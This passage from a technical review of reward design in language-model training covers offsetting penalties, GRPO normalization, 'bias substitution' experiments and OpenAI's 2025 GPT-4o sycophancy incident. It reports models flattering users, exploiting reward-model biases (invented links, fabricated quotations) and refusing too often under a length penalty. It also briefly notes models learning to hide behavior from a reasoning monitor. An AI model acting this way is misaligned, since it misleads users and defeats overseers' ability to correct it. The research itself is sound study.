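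Wu and colleagues also show that errors can offset each other without anyone planning it. In one example, two models make opposite mistakes and a third combines their outputs. Improving one of the two removes the offset, and the third model does worse even after it is retrained on the new outputs. In another example, the improved model becomes identical to the other, so the third model loses the information the older version added. Sculley and colleagues had warned that improving one component of an ensemble can reduce overall accuracy if its remaining errors resemble those of the other components. *Fixes That Fail* goes further by producing self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians from stereo images. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) had already noted that, in an image-captioning system, better component outputs do not guarantee better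 captions.

These systems pass outputs from one model to another, so they are not evidence of how often deadlocks occur among reward terms. A deadlock among reward terms should also be easier to escape. In the two-layer example, the team could install the repaired reward model, try several penalty sizes, and find that zero works best. But it would have to know that the penalty was there because of the old reward model, and it would have to pay for the extra runs.

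### What determines the right size

The penalty of 2 was right because the error was 2. If the reward model had added 3 points for a summary, the same penalty would have left the frequency at 73%, and if it had added 1 point, the penalty would have cut the frequency to 27%. A mismatch between penalty and error has a larger effect when β is smaller. If the penalty is half a point too small, summaries appear in 62% of responses when β is 1, but in more than 99% when β is 0.1.

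Developers can also misjudge the error by measuring features separately. Wang and colleagues found that deleting both the headers and the list markers from a response lowered its score by 2.4 times the sum of the reductions from deleting each alone. Penalties based on the separate measurements would therefore offset less than half of the combined effect.

A single penalty also cancels the error only if the error is the same on every prompt. Suppose the flawed reward model adds 4 points for summaries on coding questions and nothing on other questions, and half of the prompts are coding questions. The average error is 2, so the developers choose a penalty of 2. Summaries now appear in 88% of coding responses and 12% of the others. The overall frequency is 50%, so a team that monitors only the average would think the penalty had fully corrected the error. If coding questions later grow to 80%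 of the prompts, the overall frequency rises to 73% without any change to the rewards.

Rewards can differ greatly between training environments. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) examined what influenced the reward in three environments, using data from 11 models. In one environment, a judge's rating of how harmful a response was explained 65% of the variation in reward. In another, it explained only 5%, and simple features of the text, especially hedging and deflection, had more influence. If developers had tuned a penalty on harmful responses in the first environment, it would have had much less to offset in the second. The standard deviation of the reward also differed, at 0.84, 0.91 and 2.73 in the three environments, so a 1-point penalty is 1.2 standard deviations in one and less than 0.4 in another.

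The tutorial bonus gives the right frequency of summaries only while the other two terms add up to zero on tutorials. They no longer do once the reward model is repaired and scores tutorials correctly. A developer reading the code might still think the bonus safe to leave alone, because its size was based on the value of a summary in a tutorial, not on any error.

The right size for the penalty also depends on the scale of the other rewards. If the team switches to a reward model that ranks every response identically but spreads its scores twice as widely, the error becomes 4 points, and the penalty of 2 offsets only half of it. Summaries return to 88%, even though the two reward models perform equally well on the usual accuracy tests.

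At the optimum, adding an unrelated reward would not change the frequency of summaries. In the original version of GRPO it can, because the new reward changes the standard deviation that the algorithm divides by. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three rewards, one of which accounts for 91.1% of the variance of the total. Its figures imply that including this reward makes the divisor about 4.7 times as large, so the other two contribute about a fifth as much to the update as they would without it. The relative weights of the three rewards do not change.

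Suppose a new reward raised the divisor from 1 to 4.7 in the recipe with the flawed reward model. GRPO normally applies the KL penalty outside the division, so the effect is the same as multiplying β by 4.7. On ordinary prompts, the reward model's error and the penalty that corrects it would still cancel. On tutorials, the bonus would now count for only about 0.2 points, and the frequency of summaries would fall from 73% to 55%, even though nobody had changed the bonus or anything else that concerns summaries.

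Hu and colleagues also trained coding models with seven rewards and changed only the divisor. The new divisor depends on the correlations between the rewards, not on their scales. A 7-billion-parameter model solved 36 of 228 LeetCode test problems (15.8%) when trained with the usual divisor and 55 (24.1%) when trained with the new one. Three smaller models gained between 0.9 and 2.2 percentage points. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but the same rewards with the same weights can produce different models with different divisors.

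The division also gives extra weight to prompts on which the rewards barely differ, as *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains. This is useful when the small differences are real, but otherwise it amplifies noise. Removing the divisor improved both quality and diversity in a setting with reward-model scores, but made little difference on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

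Several teams have tried to remove the dependence on scale. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a medical model whose reward combines yes-or-no checks with continuous reward-model scores. In a plain sum, terms with larger ranges can outweigh critical terms with smaller ones. The developers therefore measure each reward's mean and standard deviation before reinforcement learning starts and use those values throughout. This keeps the scales fixed during training, but they depend on the starting policy's responses.

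*GDPO* (2026) normalizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) proposes the same step for models that classify images. Its explanation is that the model quickly learns to earn the format reward, which then dominates the total and dilutes the accuracy reward. This explanation is incomplete, because once every response in a group earns the format reward, that reward no longer affects the update. It can dilute the accuracy reward only while some responses still fail to earn it.

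Separate normalization divides each penalty by its own standard deviation, so penalties of 2 and 0.5 on the same responses become identical. Developers therefore have to set a penalty's strength through a weight, and the right weight still depends on the reward model. If the reward model gets better at distinguishing good answers from bad ones, its scores spread out. The 2 points it gives for a summary then become a smaller share of that spread, which makes the old penalty weight too large.

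Correlations between rewards also remain after each reward is normalized separately. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that when two rewards are positively correlated, each still strengthens the other's correlation with the total. For instance, if responses with summaries tend to be longer, a thoroughness reward that favors long answers will also make summaries more common. The penalty on summaries then has to offset this effect as well as that of the reward that favors summaries directly.

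### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that it had potential. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, more seriously, the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

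OpenAI's usual procedure resembles the one-at-a-time testing in the example. Its developers often test many small adjustments to training independently, then combine them into one model and evaluate it again before launch. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

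OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers, so the new signal probably added to the shift. The company had also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

Changes that look safe separately can have a large effect together, even if their rewards simply add up. For example, suppose half of the reference policy's responses flatter the user, β is 1, and the primary reward subtracts 4 points for flattery. The trained policy then flatters in about 2% of its responses. Now suppose three separate changes each add 1.5 points for flattery. Any one of them alone raises the frequency to about 8%, which a general test of quality could easily miss. All three together raise it to 62%, because their combined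 4.5 points outweigh the 4 points that the primary reward still subtracts.

OpenAI has not published the weights, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this happened. The primary signal could also have lost influence because its scale changed, as in the example from *CorrGRPO*, or because the developers reduced its weight.

The evaluations before launch did not catch the problem. Offline tests, including behavioral tests, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results from users, which it later called the wrong decision. The A/B tests were a poor safeguard against this failure because they relied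 partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that the version OpenAI released, known internally as HH, had won the A/B tests. People who tried HH were more likely to come back daily, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language.

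OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as intended, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this version, called GG, was sycophantic too. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. The developers could not remove the flattery and keep those gains by choosing an older model, because each version included everything its training had changed.

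OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, and the company published no runs that left out one change at a time. Other accounts put more emphasis on a single cause. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the days after the release, the company says it focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. If this was the main cause, the failure came more from a badly chosen weight than from a surprising combination of changes. Even so, the safe weight for user ratings depended on how strongly the primary reward signal discouraged flattery, and OpenAI's launch process had no test to track that dependence.

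The incident is not a documented correction cascade. OpenAI added the ratings because they are often informative (a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong), and it has not described them as a fix for behavior caused by another reward. It also has not said that it designed the primary signal to limit sycophancy. The signal may have limited sycophancy as a side effect, which would make the dependence harder to notice because the code would contain no penalty named for sycophancy.

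OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a later, deliberate correction, in which the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main non-reasoning model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new reward may not account for the whole drop. OpenAI does not say whether it still used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. If it did, the right strength for the sycophancy reward depends on that signal's weight, and a developer who changes either one should check the other.

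Some users then complained that GPT-5 was cold, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI later let customers choose a personality, including "friendly". This choice of personalities looks like another layer of correction, but neither OpenAI nor the reporters link the coldness to the sycophancy reward.

In its account of the April update, OpenAI maintains that better and more comprehensive reward signals produce better models, though it acknowledges that "each one has its quirks." It did not conclude that it should use fewer signals. The incident is consistent with OpenAI's view, since one signal had been limiting a behavior that another encouraged.

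*Two is better than one* (2026) provides some support. The researchers trained a model on mathematics with two rewards derived from its own outputs, one based on a vote among clusters of its answers and the other on its confidence. With the voting reward alone, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, reached 75.0% by step 60 but fell from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140. With the confidence reward alone, responses shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100. With both, accuracy stayed between 65% and 73% through step 200, so dropping either reward would have made training less stable. Even with both rewards, however, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260, and the researchers concluded that they also needed a regularization term.

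## How penalizing one bias shifts optimization to another

The earlier example with closing summaries had a single flawed feature, so a penalty of the right size could cancel the error completely. Real reward models give too much reward to several features, which often occur together. Length is the best-known of these features. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation between the length of 4,000 responses and their scores from a reward model trained on HH-RLHF. Later studies found reward models that also give higher scores to confident wording, agreement with the user and redundant spaces. A penalty on one of these features leaves the reward for the others in place.

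In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use the name "bias substitution" for when a correction reduces the policy's use of one flawed feature but shifts optimization to another, without improving true quality. They warn that each round of correction can leave a new bias for the next round to target, which would keep a cascade going.

### Two errors that offset each other

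An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose β is 1 and a reward model adds 1 point if a response is long and 1 point if it is confident, although neither length nor confidence makes a response better. Half of the reference policy's responses are long, and 80% of those hedge, because hedging takes words. The other half are short, and 80% of those are confident, so half of all responses are confident.

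| Share of responses | Reference policy | Trained with both errors | Trained after a penalty cancels the length error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 50% | 61% | 36% |
| Confident | 50% | 61% | 73% |

Training on the flawed reward raises both shares to 61%. The developers then subtract 1 point from every long response, which cancels the length error exactly. The share of confident responses rises to 73%, although the reward for confidence has not changed. The length error had favored long, hedged responses, so it had partly offset the confidence error, much as OpenAI's primary reward signal had limited sycophancy in GPT-4o. In this example, the penalty increases confidence by removing that offset, whereas Lamparth and colleagues describe optimization pressure moving from one feature to another.

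The share of long responses also falls below the reference policy's 50%, because the confidence error favors short ones. A team that monitors only length would conclude that the penalty is too strong. Reducing the penalty to 0.43 brings that share back to 50%, but 66% of responses are still confident.

The direction of the change depends on how length and confidence correlate in the reference policy. If 80% of the long responses were confident and 80% of the short ones hedged, the two biases would reinforce each other. The same penalty of 1 would then lessen both, reducing confident responses from 83% to 73%.

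### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in a standard training setup. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A frozen reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored each response, and they subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. At λ = 8, a 200-token response lost 16 points. They ran four seeds at each setting for 600 steps, with β at 0.02 and a limit of 256 tokens per response.

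They then asked each model 1,000 free-form trivia questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers against the reference answers. To measure sycophancy, they challenged each model's answers to other questions and counted how often it abandoned a correct one.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
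| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, calculated over groups of answers with similar confidence. AUROC is the probability that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence does not help distinguish the two. At λ = 8, the model wrote shorter responses, as intended, but it was wrong more often and stated slightly higher confidence, and that confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

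The researchers blame the penalty because reinforcement learning runs without it (λ = 0), which used the same reward model, prompts and number of steps, left confidence, calibration and TriviaQA accuracy close to their starting values. The harm also grew with λ. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, held steady, which is evidence against a general loss of ability.

It is less certain that the policy became more confident because the reward model favored confidence. The gap between average confidence and accuracy widened by 0.19 between λ = 0 and λ = 8, but lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of this and higher confidence for only 0.04. Other studies have found that reward models favor confident wording, and a length penalty discourages hedging, which adds words. But Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the Skywork model gave higher scores to more confident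 responses of equal length.

They also did not count refusals. They think refusals are unlikely to have increased, partly because the judge compared each answer with a reference answer, but the judge would also mark a refusal wrong. The penalty may mainly have damaged the model's free-form answers, with the small rise in confidence as a side effect.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The changes at λ = 4 were of borderline statistical significance. At λ = 8, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Each run used 1,000 questions, so an interval that wide suggests large differences between the four seeds.

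### Five possible outcomes of a correction

To study corrections more generally, Lamparth and colleagues define a standard way to remove a feature from a reward. Developers start with a fixed collection of prompts and responses, which the paper calls the audit distribution. They list some features, such as length, confidence and agreement, and fit the reward as a weighted sum of them. If Φ is the column of feature values and R the reward, the best-fitting weights are

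g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[ΦR],

where E is the average over the audit set. The weight on length, for example, shows how the reward changes with length when the other listed features stay the same. The correction subtracts that part of the reward:

corrected reward = R − g(length) · length.

If the developers repeat the fit on the same audit set, the weight on length is now exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged. This follows from the algebra, so the check cannot fail. The penalty in the training experiment has the same form, except that the researchers chose its size instead of estimating it.

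The taxonomy compares two policies trained to the KL-regularized optimum, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. It classifies the result by whether true quality changed and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if knowing it doesn't change a response's expected true quality, given the prompt and the other listed features.

| Change in true quality | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
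|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Lamparth and colleagues place the λ = 8 runs in the last cell, using TriviaQA accuracy as a proxy for true quality and confidence as the other spurious feature.

Overcorrection can have two causes. The penalty may be too strong, in which case a weaker one would improve quality. Or the penalized feature may be partly useful, as when a longer answer contains more information, so removing it lowers quality. Developers can distinguish the two by trying several fractions of the full correction. If none of them improves on the uncorrected reward, the feature was useful.

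The taxonomy counts any change in another spurious feature as substitution, even a decrease. In the version of the invented example where long responses are usually confident, the penalty reduces both biases and leaves true quality unchanged, which is still neutral substitution under the taxonomy's definitions. A developer using the taxonomy should report the direction of each change along with the label.

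The outcome can also depend on the audit set. In one simulation, the reward includes both length and its square, so it rises with length for typical responses but falls with length for very short ones. An audit set of typical responses gives length a weight of 1.0, and subtracting this length term from the reward leads to harmful substitution. If the audit responses are 1.5 standard deviations shorter on average, the weight is −1.4, so subtracting the term adds a bonus for length and leads to contaminated success.

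### Why a fixed audit set cannot tell the outcomes apart

Suppose four teams use the same reward model but start from different language models. The reward adds 1 point per standard deviation of length, confidence and accuracy, although only accuracy has true value. All four teams remove the length term and test the correction on the same audit set, in which the three features are uncorrelated. Their test scores are identical because they score the same responses with the same reward, and would be identical even if the test included each response's true quality.

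The differences appear only after training. If the features of each starting model's responses follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the optimal policy for a reward with weights c is also normal, with mean Σc/β. Removing the length term lowers the weight on length from 1 to 0, so the average of every other feature changes by −ρ/β, where ρ is its correlation with length. The table gives the results for β = 1, in standard deviations.

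| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

If length is uncorrelated with both of the other features, the correction has no effect on either.

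This is essentially Lamparth and colleagues' proof of their first theorem. In their version, the correlation in the second and third rows is +0.5, so the other spurious feature falls. Here the correlation is negative, so confidence rises, and the argument works equally well.

The theorem assumes a single exchange between user and model, a fixed β, and training that reaches the optimum. Rewards and features must be bounded on the starting model's responses, so the formal proof cuts off the extreme tails of the normal distributions. No listed feature can be a linear combination of the others on the audit set. Each feature must also be able to vary while the rest stay the same, which is not always possible in text, since a very short response has room for only a few exclamation marks.

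The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Audit scores may still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. Benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results when the reward models selected the best of several responses, and 0.61 when they guided reinforcement learning.

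The four cases also differ only in their starting models, but a developer usually has just one. If the audit set consists of that model's own responses and β is known, the developer can estimate what training would produce by weighting each response by exp(reward/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors responses that the starting model rarely gives. Forecasts of the effect of editing a reward use a related idea.

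Samples from the trained policies avoid this problem. A second theorem shows that they are enough to identify the outcome if the developers can measure true quality and have listed the spurious features. The proof is short because the definitions use the same averages. In the four cases above, the developers would measure confidence and accuracy in samples from the policies trained before and after the correction, and the changes in these two measures would determine the label.

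Those measurements are hard to get in practice. The developers need results from both rewards, either by training or by selecting among many samples, and a judge of quality that does not share the reward model's biases. Features missing from the list can still change unnoticed, so a good result shows only that no substitution occurred among the features the developers measured.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a fixed reward that stopped working as the policy changed. The researchers fitted a reward to 4,000 demonstrations using length and topic, and its scores correlated with length at 0.92 or higher. When they kept this reward frozen, the policy's responses grew longer and moved away from the experts' lengths. The distance between the two length distributions was 0.463 and 0.482 in two sets of runs with the frozen reward, but 0.085 and 0.065 when the reward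 was refitted during training. The researchers claim only that refitting prevented this failure.

### Tests of published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues tested two published corrections for length bias. Huang and colleagues (2025) fit a smooth curve of reward against length across many prompts and subtract it from the scores. Fein and colleagues (2026) remove a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation. Fein, Lamparth and Kochenderfer worked on both this second method and the paper that tests it.

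A 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated 64 responses to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected its highest-scoring response with and without a correction. Across all responses on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the curve method reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, as intended. But selection compares only responses to the same prompt, and among those the average correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

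The two figures can differ because some prompts call for long answers that also tend to receive high scores. Length then appears to increase the reward even if it makes no difference among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting this apparent effect creates a bias toward short answers. With a Skywork model based on Qwen3-8B, the correlation between length and reward within prompts went from +0.065 to −0.138.

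The effects on quality were small and varied between reward models. Evaluators compared responses chosen with the curve method against those chosen without a correction, adjusting for length. The curve method's responses won 48.2% to 51.2% of comparisons, significantly less than half for two reward models and significantly more for two others. The internal edit won 51.5% to 54.4% for four reward models but 46.2% for the fifth, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. On GSM8K, the curve method reduced the accuracy of that model's choices from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the internal edit left it nearly unchanged at 71.3%.

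These tests show that a correction can pass its own check and still select worse responses. The researchers did not measure other spurious features in the selected responses, so the tests do not show that another bias replaced the one being corrected. They also tested the curve method at only one strength, and a weaker version might have avoided the losses.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although two of these results come from the new tests. Of the other 25 papers, 12 report better quality in the trained policy's outputs but do not track a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 do not measure the change in true quality on the trained policy's outputs. None of the 30 measures the policy's confidence, and none reports enough to establish a clean success.

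The 30 corrections did not necessarily fail, because the survey applies a standard that most of the papers were not written to meet. The 12 positive results are some evidence that corrections can help. Lamparth and colleagues say these results are compatible even with harmful substitution, but that could be true only if the papers' own measures of quality are misleading.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) argues that methods that separate length from preference do not address the underlying problem, the reward model's poor generalization. It also criticizes the KL penalty, which limits reward hacking but restricts how far the policy can improve.

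### How far the result reaches

The main evidence for substitution in training comes from one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. The researchers also chose which features to measure. An audit by Zifan Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) suggests that the same Skywork model has other biases a policy could exploit. Of 17 candidate attributes, it rewarded 10 that a stronger judge disfavored, including invented supporting details and a fabricated quotation from an official. The audit did not test confidence, and a policy may not learn every bias in its reward model.

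Lamparth and colleagues describe the nearest independent evidence, from Miao and colleagues (2025), who used a similar length penalty with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and a different reward model. Quality still declined late in training, and the policies became overcautious and refused too often. Miao and colleagues gave examples of the refusals but did not compare how often penalized and unpenalized policies refused. A penalty based on a monitor of the model's reasoning can also teach the model to hide the penalized behavior instead of giving it up.

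A length penalty might also affect sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where other users had judged the writer to be at fault. After adjustment for the model and the post, responses that endorsed the writer's behavior were 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0). When the researchers instead measured endorsement with a separate yes-or-no verdict from each model, the difference was only 15 characters and could have been zero.

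A length penalty could therefore favor endorsement, but the association is observational, and the training experiment found no significant increase in sycophancy. That experiment tested a different behavior, abandoning a correct answer under pressure, which the model already did 65% of the time before training. The relationship with length may also vary with the kind of sycophancy. Beigi and colleagues (2026) found that training a policy to exploit either sycophancy or verbosity increased the other, so correcting one might reduce both.

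Some length penalties improve training. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a policy trained without a penalty wrote longer and longer answers while the length of its reasoning barely changed. With a penalty, reasoning and answers grew together, and the answers stayed shorter. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports a larger success with a method that rescales rewards within each group. Ordinary GRPO increased Qwen3-8B's average response length on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The new method kept it at 1,178 while raising the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8. This result shows that controlling length need not reduce quality, although a chat score alone cannot rule out that some of the gain came from exploiting another bias.

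A length penalty can do harm for reasons other than substitution. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the researchers reduced the reward for reasoning longer than 8,000 tokens, down to zero at 16,000. Accuracy on the CL-bench benchmark fell from 24.6% to 20.91%. They suggest that the penalty discouraged reasoning that some tasks require, which would make the drop a result of overcorrection.

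*DLER* (2025) describes a length penalty that led to a loss of training signal. Any response over a length limit received zero reward. On many prompts, all 16 responses exceeded the limit, and later in training all 16 succeeded on nearly 40% of prompts. The policy learned nothing from either kind of prompt because every response received the same reward. The model settled at about 2,000 tokens per response, although the limit was 4,000. The developers then discarded prompts with uniform rewards and sampled new ones until the batch was full. This second correction addressed a side effect of the first, even though no other bias had replaced length.

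## How far the combined incentive can be predicted and read

Developers can know every term in a training reward and still not know what the trained policy will do. They can work out the effect of each term separately only if the rewarded behaviors occur independently of each other in the policy's responses and the reward for one behavior does not depend on whether another is present.

### When each term has its own effect

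Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, state the condition of independence explicitly. They treat the reward as a set of classifiers, one for each concept the developers care about, and write the optimal policy as

p(y) ∝ π₀(y) · c₁(y)^(1/β) · c₂(y)^(1/β) · …,

where cᵢ(y) is the score of response y for concept i. Each concept contributes its own factor, so a developer could in principle divide one out and leave the others alone. The product holds even when the concepts are correlated. Independence matters for the next step, from the factors to how often each behavior appears.

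Suppose β is 1, half of the reference policy's responses have headers, half have emoji, and the two occur independently. A reward of 1 point for headers raises their share to 73% and leaves emoji at 50%. But if 80% of responses with headers also have emoji, and only 20% of the others do, the same reward raises emoji to 64%, although no reward term concerns emoji.

The other condition fails if a response earns 1 point for having headers or emoji but nothing extra for having both. Even if headers and emoji occur independently, headers rise only to 59%, because half of the responses without headers earn the point with emoji. If the developers later suppress emoji completely, headers rise to 73%, because they are then the only way to earn the point.

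Bhalla and colleagues tested how correlation affects corrections for formatting. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a public post-training dataset, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO increased the formatting in the answers. They repeated the training while trying to block just one of five attributes (bold text, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules or tables), then counted all five by searching the output.

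Corrections aimed at one attribute generally reduced the others too, often strongly. A simple classifier trained to detect one attribute behaved more like a detector of heavy styling in general. Corrections that used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many narrow features, had smaller side effects but also removed less of the target attribute. The side effects might suit a developer who wants plainer answers, but not one who wants to remove emoji and keep tables.

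Narrower behaviors were harder to correct. DPO on the same data made the model more sycophantic about speculative physics, more willing to write questionable fan fiction, better at naming the benchmark a question came from, and more likely to add links, nearly all invented, on sensitive topics. The best correction for each behavior reduced it on average, but only the drop in links was statistically reliable. After the researchers filtered out the fan-fiction examples, DPO still strengthened that behavior somewhat. They suggest that the model had already learned it from a larger set of examples in the fine-tuning data, so rewarding related writing strengthened it.

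### Forecasting an edit from samples and scores

Developers may not need to separate the terms if they only want to know what a particular edit to the reward will do. Wang and colleagues tested two ways to predict an edit's effect before training.

One uses the price of a feature, which is how much a response's score falls, on average, when a program deletes the feature and keeps every other character. The other skips the features and looks at the edit as a whole. Let Δr(y) be the new reward of response y minus its old reward. For a small edit, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by about 1 + (Δr(y) − average Δr)/β. The average of any feature f therefore changes by

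change in f ≈ κ · Cov(f, Δr),

with κ = 1/β. The covariance is positive when responses with more of the feature gain more from the edit. Wang and colleagues compute it among responses to the same prompt and then average over prompts, because responses compete for probability only within a prompt. They also derive the same form for the early part of training, where κ is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps and does not depend on β.

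The covariance predictor requires samples from the current policy and two scores for each sample. The price predictor multiplies each feature's change in price by that feature's covariance with f and adds up the results. The two predictors agree if the edit is a plain sum of price changes on the listed features.

In an invented example, four responses to one prompt have lengths of 200, 300, 500 and 600 tokens, and only the two longest have headers. A new reward model leaves the scores of the two short responses unchanged, raises the third by 1 point and raises the fourth by 2. Deleting the headers from either long response now lowers its score by 1 point more than before, so the price of headers has risen by 1. The fourth response's other point comes from something the deletion leaves in place. With κ at 0.1, the price predictor forecasts a rise of 7.5 tokens in average length, while the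 covariance predictor forecasts 12.5.

### The experiment with 54 runs

Wang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy against a proxy reward model of the same size, which was trained on 3,000 preference pairs. They used the average of two stronger Skywork reward models, called the gold reward, as a stand-in for true quality. These models come from an earlier study of audits, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026). The training algorithm, RLOO, resembles GRPO but does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation.

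The researchers changed how much four features added to the proxy's score: headers and bold text, list markers, a closing summary, and a list of outside resources. They retrained the proxy on its original pairs and about 3,000 new ones, most of which compared a response with a copy that lacked one feature. Every version of the proxy was trained on the same pairs, and only the labels differed. To label a new pair, the researchers took the original proxy's score margin in favor of the intact response, added the intended increase for the missing feature, and converted the sum to a Bradley–Terry probability.

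The placebo version went through the same retraining as the others, but its labels kept the original rewards and penalties. Comparing the other runs with it separates the effect of the new rewards and penalties from the effect of retraining.

Four features, each with a higher or lower weight, give 16 combinations. The researchers built eight, chosen so that each weight was high in four and low in four, and each high-low combination of any two weights appeared twice. This fractional factorial design let them estimate each feature's effect from all eight versions instead of a single comparison. However, it cannot separate some interactions from each other, including the interaction between headers and list markers and the one between summaries and resource lists.

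The experiment started from six policies already trained for 600 steps against the original proxy. The researchers trained each policy for another 50 steps with the placebo, then branched it into nine runs of 200 steps, one with the placebo and one with each edited version. Before starting any of these 54 runs, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts at every branch point and fixed their forecasts.

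Response length grew out of control in two of the eight versions, both of which raised the price of closing summaries and lowered the price of headers. By step 200, 48% of responses in one and 30% in the other had reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, compared with 2% to 3% under the placebo. This did not happen in the two versions that raised both prices or the two that lowered both. The analysis plan treated any version with more than 10% of responses at the limit as descriptive, so the main results cover the other six. Excluding the two versions did not inflate the covariance predictor's result, since it explained 82% of the response without them and 83% with them. The price predictor's share fell from 50% to 15% when they were included.

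Six versions and four features make 24 changes to forecast. For 20 of them, the covariance predictor gave the same direction at all six starting policies, and it was right about all 20 over steps 160 to 200. The price predictor also got 20 out of 20 directions right. The covariance predictor did better on the sizes of the changes, which were measured for headers, list markers and length. It scored 82% (95% confidence interval 80% to 88%), and the price predictor scored 50% (46% to 53%). Both percentages depend on a value of κ fitted to the results for each feature, so they measure how well the forecasts captured relative sizes, not absolute ones.

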